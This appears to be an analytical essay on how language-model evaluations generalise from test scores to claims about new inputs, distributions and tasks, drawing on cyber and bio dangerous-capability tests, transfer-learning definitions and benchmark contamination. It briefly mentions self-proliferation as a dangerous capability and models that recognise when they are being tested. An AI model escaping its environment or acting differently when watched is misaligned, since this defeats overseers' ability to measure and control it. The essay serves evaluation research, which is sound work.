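# Generalisation to new inputs, new distributions and new tasks in evaluations of language model capabilities

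## What an evaluation observes and what it is used to claim

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It acquires its abilities in training, first on a very large body of text and then, in most current models, on problems with feedback on its answers. An evaluation is a structured test in which an evaluator gives the model problems, records what it does and scores the results. Companies, governments and academic groups run evaluations to compare models and track progress. Since about 2023, some have also used them to judge whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it on its own.

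All of these uses depend on generalisation. An evaluator watches a model work on a few dozen or a few hundred problems in an artificial setting, then makes a claim about other problems in other settings. Researchers say a model generalises when it can handle new inputs of a familiar kind, a changed mix of inputs, or a new kind of task. These are three separate claims, and a single score rarely supports all of them.

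### How a test works

A test is made up of items, each a single question, prompt or exercise. A task is a distribution over items (which items can come up, and how often) together with a rule for scoring the answers. In the simplest format, a program marks short answers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes more demanding formats. In a long-form task, the model writes, say, a complete laboratory protocol. In an agent task, it works through an open-ended environment such as a simulated computer network. An uplift study measures how much better people do with the model than without it. AISI normally repeats each task ten times per model, because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

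In computer security, the usual test item is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares about fifteen security benchmarks and shows that their scoring rules vary widely. The same percentage on two benchmarks can therefore describe quite different performances. Many benchmarks report the average success rate on a single attempt, written pass@1. OpenAI passes a model on one of its simulated networks if any of 16 attempts succeeds. ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, gives partial credit across 16 steps. CyberGym asks the model to crash a program through a particular flaw, and counts the crash only if it no longer occurs once the flaw is patched.

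A model on its own only produces text, so to act it needs a scaffold, the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. The choice of scaffold can change the result considerably. AISI found that the gap between the best scaffold from outside developers and a minimal one was widest in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, by almost 40%.

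Scaffolding is one part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. Evaluators can easily do too little elicitation. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step improved its answers significantly. Anthropic (2026) records, in the public log of changes to its safety policy, that some of its tests under the policy's first version lacked this basic technique. More computation also helps. When AISI tested a recent Anthropic model on simulated networks, results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For such reasons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, treats the ability shown in any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may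 do in real use.

The evaluator observes one model in one scaffold, with a certain amount of effort and computation, on one set of items and under one scoring rule.

### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do, or help people do, something that causes severe harm. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023). The paper distinguishes what a model is able to do from what it is inclined to do, and calls tests of inclination "alignment evaluations". It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including offensive hacking, deception, help with weapons, and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its local environment and acquires money and computers to run further AI systems. It also proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient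 for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Evaluators therefore often test a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, because a refusal would hide the capability they want to measure.

The Google report *Gemini* (2023) records that the company's models at the time solved entry-level capture-the-flag exercises but struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a fuller programme of such tests in 2024, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still cites their paper alongside that of Shevlane and colleagues. No model could complete any expert-level exercise before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model, which Anthropic announced in April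 2026, succeeds on exercises at that level 73% of the time.

An evaluator cannot attack a working hospital or release a pathogen to find out whether a model's help was enough, so the test has to use a proxy task, a safe and measurable stand-in for the harmful one. Even a perfect proxy would measure only the potential for harm. According to the definition in *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for these evaluations, realised harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and which filters act on the output. It also depends on what the user already has. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls a skill dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Advice on laboratory work may remove the last obstacle for a well-equipped team but barely help a novice who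 has no materials.

Developers connect test results to decisions through capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated risk management frameworks in 2025. These frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

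OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-secured targets. One way to reach "Critical" is to find unknown flaws in many well-secured, critical, real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also defines its thresholds by what a system can do. One covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

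Each of these definitions describes an ability in the world, not a test score, so somebody has to argue from the score to the ability. Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in any detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests as proxies and sets an "indicative threshold" for each, a score at which the model may have reached the real threshold. It can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks led by human experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

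The argument can take several forms, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, sorts by method:

- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the evaluator infers that it is no more dangerous.
- A bottleneck assessment tests one ability that experts believe stands between an attacker and success, such as practical laboratory skill.
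- A threat simulation rehearses a long stretch of the harmful scenario from end to end, so the conclusion no longer hangs on the experts having picked the right bottleneck.

OpenAI has recently used evaluations to argue both that one model was below its Critical threshold and that another had reached it. The system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, placed it below Critical because in testing it could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. For the next model, Astra, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach it. "Cannot rule out" is a much weaker statement than "has reached", but either can trigger precautions. Ruling out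 a threshold is also getting harder. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that doing so for its threshold on automated AI research required more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI's framework is changing too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on its way.

### Two questions about generalisation

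Comparing an evaluation score with a threshold raises two questions that discussions of evaluation often confuse. The first is how well what the model learned in training carries over to the test. The second is how well the test result predicts what happens outside the test, which researchers call external validity.

Either kind of generalisation can occur without the other. Suppose two models each break into the same web server in a sandbox, an isolated computer system built for testing. The first model generalises, because it works out by itself how to exploit a flaw unlike anything in its training data. But its method involves thousands of noisy probes, which in a real company would set off an alarm and lead the security staff to cut the connection, so the finding does not generalise. The second model does not generalise, because it reproduces, line by line, an attack from its training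 data. The finding still generalises if many companies run the same unpatched server, since the memorised attack will work on them too. An evaluator who discarded this result because the model had only memorised the attack would miss a real danger.

Published safety reports do not always distinguish what an evaluation observed from what it is used to claim. *The Evaluation Differential*, a 2026 paper on models that recognise when they are being tested, notes that system cards present observed behaviour alongside safety conclusions. It finds that the inference between them is rarely explicit enough to show which claims the evidence supports.

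OpenAI faced both questions with Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which raised concerns about contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws in the same browser engine that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is good evidence about the model, because recall cannot explain an attack on an unknown flaw. It is weaker evidence that the model meets the threshold, which concerns many hardened systems, because every item came from one piece of software. Experts therefore also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that took over the host machine when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account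 full control of the operating system. These targets are much closer to the ones in the threshold's definition, but extending the results to "many" systems still required judgement.

AISI drew a narrower conclusion from its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would trigger an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model did not complete a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, but AISI noted that it had got stuck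 in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, in The Decoder, reports that a newer version later completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

In biology, measurements have shown a gap between a proxy and the real task. AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This does not show that they could carry out the protocol. CSIS compares the AISI result with a laboratory trial of 153 participants, which found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed the multi-stage work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for later ones.

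### An invented example

The following example is invented and simpler than any real evaluation. An evaluator must judge whether a model could break into a company network defended by up-to-date software, monitoring tools and staff who respond to alarms. The evaluator cannot attack a real company, so they give the model 200 security exercises in an undefended sandbox, with a scaffold that lets it run commands. The exercises come from ten families, 20 from each. One family covers flaws in web applications, another covers mistakes in the use of encryption, and a third covers ways to get from an ordinary user account to full control of a machine.

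In outcome A, the model solves none of the exercises. In outcome B, it solves all 60 exercises in three families and none in the other seven.

We cannot conclude from A that the model cannot break in, or from B that it is 30% of the way there, because both results leave the two questions open. In A, the model may lack the skills, or a poor scaffold may have kept it from using them, and the company may be open to a kind of attack that none of the ten families covers. In B, the model may have learned three techniques thoroughly, or it may have seen those 60 exercises and their solutions in training. Either way, the evaluator still has to find out whether three techniques are enough to get into the network, or whether the attack would stop at the first step that needs one of the other seven.

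## Where a new distribution ends and a new task begins

Suppose the evaluator in that example adds 20 exercises on flaws in router software, and the model solves 12 of them. One colleague reports that the model copes with a changed mix of security exercises, while another reports that it has succeeded at a task that was new to it. Both describe the same 12 successes, but the second report sounds much more alarming. To choose between them, we need to know what makes two tasks different, and researchers have given several conflicting answers.

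Whether a change counts as a new distribution or a new task affects how much new testing the evaluator has to do. If the same kinds of exercise appear in different proportions, the evaluator can often reweight the old results to match. If the standard for a correct answer has changed, reweighting does not help, and someone has to collect and mark new examples.

### Domains, tasks and three kinds of shift

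The usual starting point is transfer learning, the study of how to use what a system learned on one problem to help with another. *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) splits a learning problem into a domain and a task. A domain is an input space X and a probability distribution P(X), which describes how often each input occurs. A task is a label space Y, the set of possible answers, and P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input.

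Their running example is a program that sorts documents. The domain changes if the documents are in another language or cover other topics. The task changes if the program must choose among ten categories instead of two, or if the same document now belongs in a different category. In their scheme, a system that moves to a new task needs some labelled examples from it.

We can derive the main kinds of distribution shift by writing the joint probability of inputs and answers in two ways:

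P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

In *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, Kouw and Loog (2018) describe three simple cases of distribution shift, in each of which one factor of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes while the other stays fixed.

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. A pollster who stands in the main square to ask whether a city is overpopulated meets too many people who live in the centre. Each person's opinion is the same as it would be on the doorstep, but the mix of people is wrong.
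- In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. A program predicts whether flu patients will recover or develop complications, and then the doctors start to count more conditions as complications.
- In prior shift, which many other researchers call label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. A factory adopts a better maintenance policy and has fewer faults, but each fault looks the way it always did.

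Under Pan and Yang's definitions, covariate shift gives a new domain with the same task, and concept shift gives a new task. Prior shift is harder to classify. Suppose a model flags functions in a program that contain a security flaw, and a certain coding habit appears in 80% of flawed functions and 20% of sound ones. If half of all functions are flawed, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a function with the habit is flawed as (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 80%. If only a tenth are flawed, the chance is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 31%. The definition of a flaw is the same in both cases, but P(Y|X) has changed, so by Pan and Yang's definitions the model has a new task. They accept this consequence, since their own example of a change in P(Y|X) is a pair of document collections with different balances of categories.

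The oddity disappears when the input determines the answer. If the input includes enough of the program to establish whether the function is flawed, then P(Y|X) is 0 or 1 for each input, however common flaws are. A change in the frequency of flaws then changes only how often each input appears, so prior shift becomes a special case of covariate shift. Many items in language model tests are like this, since a sum or a programming exercise has a fixed standard of correctness.

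Unlike Pan and Yang, Kouw and Loog include the answers in the domain, so by their definition a change in P(Y|X) alone produces a new domain. *Bayesian Transfer Learning* (2023) still found no standard technical definition of transfer learning.

### How language researchers use the terms

The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classified 619 generalisation experiments from 449 natural language processing papers along five axes: why the researchers ran the test, what type of generalisation they tested for, what kind of shift separated the training data from the test data, where the shift came from, and at which stage of training or testing it occurred.

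Two of the taxonomy's six types of generalisation, cross-task generalisation and robustness, fall on either side of the boundary between new tasks and new distributions. Cross-task generalisation is the ability of one model to handle several language problems, such as translation and question answering. GenBench, the website that accompanies the taxonomy, defines robustness as how well a model copes with different input distributions that represent the same task.

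In one well-known failure of robustness, models had to read two sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The people who wrote the examples had tended to put negations in the contradictory sentences, and models learned to pick the answer from the second sentence alone. They did well on test items from the same source and badly on other collections. By Pan and Yang's definitions, the domain changed and the task stayed the same. But the models had never learned the task, only a shortcut that agreed with it on the original data.

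Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X), which Kouw and Loog call "concept shift". Readers therefore have to check which probability a writer means by "label shift".

| What changes | What stays the same | Kouw and Loog | Hupkes and colleagues | On Pan and Yang's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often each input occurs | The right answer to each input | Covariate shift | Covariate shift | New domain, same task |
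| How often each answer occurs | What the inputs with a given answer look like | Prior shift | No separate name | New domain, and also a new task unless the input settles the answer |
| The right answer to each input | How often each input occurs | Concept shift | Label shift | Same domain, new task |
| Both the inputs and the right answers | Nothing | General domain shift | Full shift | New domain and new task |

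The taxonomy also includes the "assumed shift", in which researchers say the test data differ from the training data but have not checked, often because the developer has not published the training data. Most outside evaluators of frontier models are in this position.

### A task as items plus a judge

Pan and Yang had in mind a system that learns one task at a time. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) gives a definition made for testing general-purpose models. It defines a task t as a pair (Q, φ), where Q is the distribution over items and φ is the scoring rule, or judge, which turns an item and the model's output into a result. To test a model f, the evaluator draws an item I from Q, collects the output O and records L = φ(I, O). If L is a number, its average over many draws is the model's score on the task.

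A task family is the set of tasks that a claim is about. A capability is any function of the model's results across that family, such as the list of its average scores on each task or the worst of those scores. In outcome B of the invented example, we can treat each of the ten groups of exercises as one task. The list then has three scores of 100% and seven of 0%, so the average is 30%, the worst score is 0% and the best is 100%. All of these are capabilities, but they suit different purposes. A company that wants to hire the model as a security tester should look at the worst score, while one that fears an intruder with a single good technique should look at the best.

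The distribution of items is part of the task here, so a covariate shift produces a new task, where Pan and Yang would see the same task in a new domain. Wu and colleagues attach the claim to the family, which may contain any number of tasks that share a judge and differ in their items. As long as a task belongs to the family, calling it "the same task with other inputs" makes no difference to their theorems on when a finite test can support a claim about the whole family.

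### Environments

When a model acts as an agent, its result depends on the system it acts on as well as on the question. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward, describes such a setting as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk et al., 2021) bases its definitions of generalisation on a version with an added context, which stays fixed throughout an episode. Each value of the context specifies one decision process, with its own transition rule and reward. Researchers can train an agent on some contexts and test it on others.

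An environment is one such context. It includes the tools, the system under attack, the people involved and the time allowed. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the context changes physical properties such as gravity and friction while the reward stays the same, so the agent has the same task in a new environment. But the formalism also lets the context change the reward. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) includes both kinds of parameter and describes those that modify the reward as specifying the task. *Explore-Go* (2024) uses "context" and "task" interchangeably, so its terms don't distinguish a new environment from a new task.

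The distinction is useful in security tests. AISI's simulated corporate network had no defenders, which was a feature of the environment because defenders would change what happens after the model acts. The test also had no penalty for setting off alarms, which was a feature of the scoring rule. An evaluator would have to build a different network to add defenders, but could start by rescoring the recorded runs to add a penalty, although a model that had been told about the penalty might have acted differently.

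### The argument that the distinction collapses

Switching a language model to a new task usually requires only a different instruction. One could therefore argue that no task is new to the model.

A prompt x = (i, u) consists of an instruction i and the text u it applies to. In one test the instruction is "translate this into French", and in another it is "summarise this". If we treat only u as the input, the right answer for the same text differs between the tests, so they are two tasks under Pan and Yang's definition. But the model receives the whole prompt x, and the right response to a given x is the same in both tests. A single P(Y|X) therefore covers both, and they differ only in P(X), because their prompts contain different instructions. The same holds for any two tasks with different instructions, so a new task of this kind is only a shift in P(X).

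The core of this argument comes from Hupkes and colleagues, who point out that "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software but may be praise in a review of mascara. For a program that sees only the sentence, the same input has contradictory correct answers. Adding a word that identifies the product removes the conflict and leaves only a covariate shift (a change in the inputs), or no shift if the training data contained both kinds of review. Prompts likewise turn a change of task into a covariate shift, or into no shift if the training data covered both tasks.

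The algebra is right, but it doesn't make performance on a new task easier to predict. In a test made up entirely of translation prompts, a prompt that asks for a summary has no chance of appearing. The two distributions therefore lack overlap, which requires that every kind of input met in use could also have come up in the test. Kouw and Loog give a bound on the error of a reweighted classifier, but it holds only while a certain measure of distance between the two distributions is finite, and without overlap that distance is infinite. Anyone who wants to use translation scores to predict how well a model summarises still needs an assumption about how the model works, or some summaries to mark.

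The argument also depends on the assumption that the prompt determines what counts as a good answer. Suppose two evaluators give a model the same prompt, telling it to retrieve the flag from a server, but one of them fails any run that sets off an alarm. An attack that retrieves the flag and sets off an alarm then passes with one evaluator and fails with the other. P(Y|X) has changed, and the evaluators have given the model different tasks. Adding the alarm rule to the prompt would restore the single function, but it would also change the test.

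Whether a change counts as a shift in inputs or a shift in correct answers depends on how much of the situation we include in X. This was already true of product reviews, but it is more obvious with prompts.

### Scoring rule, skill and intended use

If the prompt cannot be used to decide where one task ends, the most concrete alternative is the scoring rule. It is written down, and an evaluator can compare two rules without knowing anything about the model. But it is hard to say when two rules are the same. The same program can mark sums and history questions by comparing answers with a key, so if the program alone is the rule, arithmetic and history are one task. If the key is part of the rule, each new key creates a new task, which gives too many tasks. Minor changes to the rule are also a problem. If OpenAI allowed one attempt instead of 16 on its simulated networks, the old and new scores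 would not be comparable, but few people would say the model had a new task.

Most people probably have skill in mind when they talk about tasks. On this view, two sets of items belong to the same task if the same skill solves both. But evaluators can't observe a skill directly. They infer it from success on items, so it would be circular to use it to explain why success on some items should predict success on others. Different solvers may also use different skills on the same item. For example, the models that looked for negations answered logic questions without using logic. A judgement based on skill therefore applies to a particular model on a particular task.

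The third candidate is intended use. Wu and colleagues define the family by the tasks a model may encounter after deployment, and they note that different families express different goals. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the threshold largely determines the family. OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity, for instance, concerns unknown flaws in many hardened systems, so exercises with published solutions are at best a proxy. An evaluator who chooses the family after seeing the results can make almost any score look good or bad, but writing the family down beforehand largely prevents this. A more serious limit is that intended use has no bearing on what the model learned, so the model may be familiar with every item in the family or with none.

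I don't expect any one of these criteria to replace the others. Intended use is the best guide to how broadly a finding must apply, and skill is closer to what we want to know about the model's learning. The scoring rule is mainly useful as a warning, because when it changes, old scores can no longer be interpreted the same way.

### Longer sums and unfamiliar weaknesses

Suppose a model is trained to add numbers of up to five digits, then tested on twelve-digit numbers. The scoring rule is the same, since the right answer is still a + b. Under Pan and Yang's definitions, this is covariate shift with no overlap between the training and test sums. Wu and colleagues treat each sum as its own task with one item and define the capability over all pairs of numbers, so they draw no border between short and long sums.

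Defining a task by the skill it requires gives a less stable answer, because the skill depends on the model and its tools. A model that adds column by column and carries the digits can add longer numbers by repeating the same steps, while one that has memorised common short sums needs a new method. A set of programming problems described below ranks "Sum Two Integers" among its easiest and "Big Integer Addition" two levels higher. The same line of Python solves both, but a program in a language without built-in large integers has to work through the digits itself, which presumably explains the ranking.

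It seems best to call long addition the same task under a changed distribution, because the same rule determines the right answer at every length. Hupkes and colleagues likewise treat length as a property by which researchers can divide their data, and cite a translation study that put the longer sentences in the test set. But calling it the same task doesn't justify assuming that a model that adds short numbers correctly will also add long ones correctly. Tests with numbers of up to five digits may cover everything needed for checking restaurant bills, but they cover almost nothing of interest for cryptography, where numbers run to hundreds of digits.

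A familiar type of security exercise can contain an unfamiliar weakness. For example, a model may have often attacked web applications by entering database commands into a form, while a new exercise requires it to exploit a mistake in how the server handles two requests that arrive at once. The format, tools, scoring rule and kind of flag are the same. Some of the model's skills carry over, such as exploring the site, reading error messages and writing scripts, but its ability to recognise the weakness may not.

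The scoring rule is a poor guide for a safety evaluator here because it groups the new exercise with the old ones. A model that solves 19 familiar exercises and fails the unfamiliar one scores 95%. That score is a fair summary of the model's ability to carry out routine attacks with known techniques. But only the failed exercise is evidence about whether the model can discover unknown flaws, and the average hides that result. The evaluator should report it separately, however they classify the exercise.

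### Familiar problems in obscure languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests the third hard case by asking models to solve 80 short programming problems, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty, in five deliberately strange programming languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a tape of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 programs run across a two-dimensional grid. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda has functions but no variables, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. A model solves a problem only if its program prints exactly the right output for all six test inputs.

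The languages are rare as well as strange. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 GitHub projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare. They tested five leading models of early 2026 with five prompting methods. Every prompt included documentation for the language, and the more elaborate methods let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing what had gone wrong.

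In both Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and two of the other models solved 79. In the five obscure languages, the best result was 9 out of 80, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and no model solved any problem above the easiest level. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

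Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to the scarcity of these languages in training data. One of them solved most of the problems using the same documentation, so the problems are solvable, but nobody has measured how other people would do. The design cannot fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, because the languages' inventors deliberately made them awkward. Sharma and Chopra concede that a causal claim would need something like an artificial language whose presence in the training data researchers could control. The errors also varied by language. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, at least 70% of GPT-5.4's first attempts broke the rules of the language and never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most first attempts were valid code, but many computed the wrong thing.

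A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could edit files, run programs any number of times, keep their files from one problem to the next and submit up to three answers to each. GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%.

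In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it by hand. Opus first tried to add two integers in Brainfuck with 1,884 bytes of handwritten code, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck and passed every test. With generators banned, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus.

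Under Pan and Yang's definition, whether programming in Brainfuck is a new task for a model that knows Python depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the problem statement alone, it is a new task, because the right answer to "add two integers" is now a different program. If the input includes the name of the language, only the prompts have changed. The scoring rule doesn't settle the question either, because the six outputs have to match in both languages but come from different interpreters.

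Under the skill criterion, whether Brainfuck counts as a new task depends on the agent. An agent that writes Brainfuck by hand has to keep track of every memory cell, which Python programmers never do, whereas an agent with a generator does most of its work in Python. Sharma and colleagues also tried to teach models the generator method. Written advice to use generators did not change Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 12 out of 80 Brainfuck problems, but a library of ready-made generator code raised it to 64. Sonnet could therefore use generator code that it had not managed to write itself. With the same library, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7.

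The environment accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. GPT-5.4 solved at most 5 of 80 Brainfuck problems in the first study. In the second, it solved 29 with an agent's tools but no generators, and 79 with generators. The studies used the same problems and language but differed in several other details, so these gains show the environment's effect only roughly. Still, the score of 5 greatly understated what the model could do in an unfamiliar language. Sharma and colleagues are careful about the word "unfamiliar" and do not claim that these languages are absent from the strongest models' training data, which they cannot inspect.

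Which of these numbers a safety evaluator should quote depends on the intended use. An attacker who wants to damage a factory might have to program a controller in its manufacturer's own little-known language. If they had software to run that code, they could test it as often as they liked, and no rule would stop them from using a generator. In that case, the 79 is a better guide than the 29 or the 5. Scores in familiar languages would be a poor guide. On SWE-bench Verified, where the repairs are in Python, Kimi K2.5 came within two percentage points of GPT-5.4, but it solved about a ninth as many problems in the obscure languages.

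## New to whom: the model, its developer or the test

Whether Brainfuck was a new task depends partly on whose experience we compare it with, so Sharma and colleagues could not have settled the question from the models' training data alone, even if they had been able to inspect it. A chess position that has never occurred is new to both the program that has to find a move and its programmer, but the programmer knew the rules and wrote the program to handle any legal position.

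### Novelty for the system and for its developer

The distinction between what is new to a system and what is new to its developer is central to François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A system shows "system-centric generalisation" when it handles situations it has not met before, and "developer-aware generalisation" when it handles situations that neither it nor its developer has met. Chollet wanted the stricter notion because developers can put their own understanding into a system, through built-in rules or huge amounts of well-chosen training data. With enough of either, they can get the system to almost any level of skill at a given task, and its score is then little evidence of how it would cope with a task they had not prepared for.

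He also ranked generalisation by how far the new situation lies from familiar ones:

- Local generalisation covers new inputs from a known distribution, for one task or a well-defined set of tasks. A program that recognises cats in new photographs has it.
- Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developer could not foresee. One of Chollet's examples is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee.
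- Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. Chollet's only examples were living things, above all humans.

An evaluator can test local generalisation by drawing more items from the same task. Testing broad generalisation requires a task family that includes some tasks the developer did not anticipate. Extreme generalisation is much harder to test, because nobody can write down the family in advance.

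The same result can fall at different points on this scale, depending on how the developer trained the model. If the model that solved 12 of the 20 router exercises had never trained on anything about routers, its successes would be some evidence of broad generalisation. If its developer had trained it on ten thousand automatically generated router exercises, the same 12 successes would be local generalisation, even though all 20 exercises were new to the model.

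### Finding out what a model has seen

Someone who has a model's training data can search it for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This catches exact copies, but it misses translations, paraphrases and forum posts that explain a solution without quoting the question.

Most outside evaluators lack the training data and must work from the model's behaviour. They can give it the first half of an item and check whether it supplies the rest word for word. Yonatan Oren and colleagues (2023) devised a statistical test that uses the order of the items. A model that was not trained on a benchmark should not assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, so a clearly higher probability for the published order is evidence that the benchmark file was in the training data. The test needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of text, which many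 companies do not release. Evaluators can also write new items and check whether the score falls. A negative result from any of these checks is weak evidence that the items were absent from the training data, because training on an item can improve a model's score even if the model cannot reproduce the item.

A model's reasoning sometimes reveals that it has trained on material from a benchmark. In the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, which grew out of Chollet's essay, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt did not name the benchmark or explain the numbers, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the benchmark's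 colour code. This is strong evidence that the model had trained on a good deal of ARC material, though not that it had seen the private puzzles in the test.

### Practice on the type of task

A model that was not trained on a test's items may still have been trained on others of the same type, much as a student practises on past exam papers. In a 2024 paper, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt called this "training on the test task" and argued that it distorts comparisons between models, though it is not cheating.

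Three researchers tested more than fifty models on two benchmarks that were then standard, one of multiple-choice exam questions and the other of school mathematics problems. Models released after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on each type of task and tested them all again. The newer models' advantage largely disappeared, which suggests that much of it had come from earlier training on these types of task.

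Those models are now obsolete, but practice has since become far more systematic. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating the cycle can produce millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first benchmark and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). After a model has practised that much, a private puzzle that nobody has seen before can still closely resemble hundreds that the model has solved.

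Whether prior practice matters depends on what the score is used to show. A model that has practised on a million grid puzzles can solve grid puzzles, and its score is useful to an employer who needs them solved. The score is misleading only as evidence about tasks that nobody prepared the model for. Giving every model the same practice makes comparisons fairer, but it does not solve this problem, because it still measures what models can do after preparation. It also requires the ability to train the models, which outside evaluators often lack.

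### A benchmark designed to be new

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make preparation harder. It consists of 135 small handmade games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied on very basic ideas, for instance that objects persist and can collide.

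They also needed the games to differ from one another. As a practical check, they asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Anyone can play the 25 public games, while the foundation keeps 55 hidden for testing commercial models and another 55 hidden for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so the test deliberately gives models games that differ from those their developers can study.

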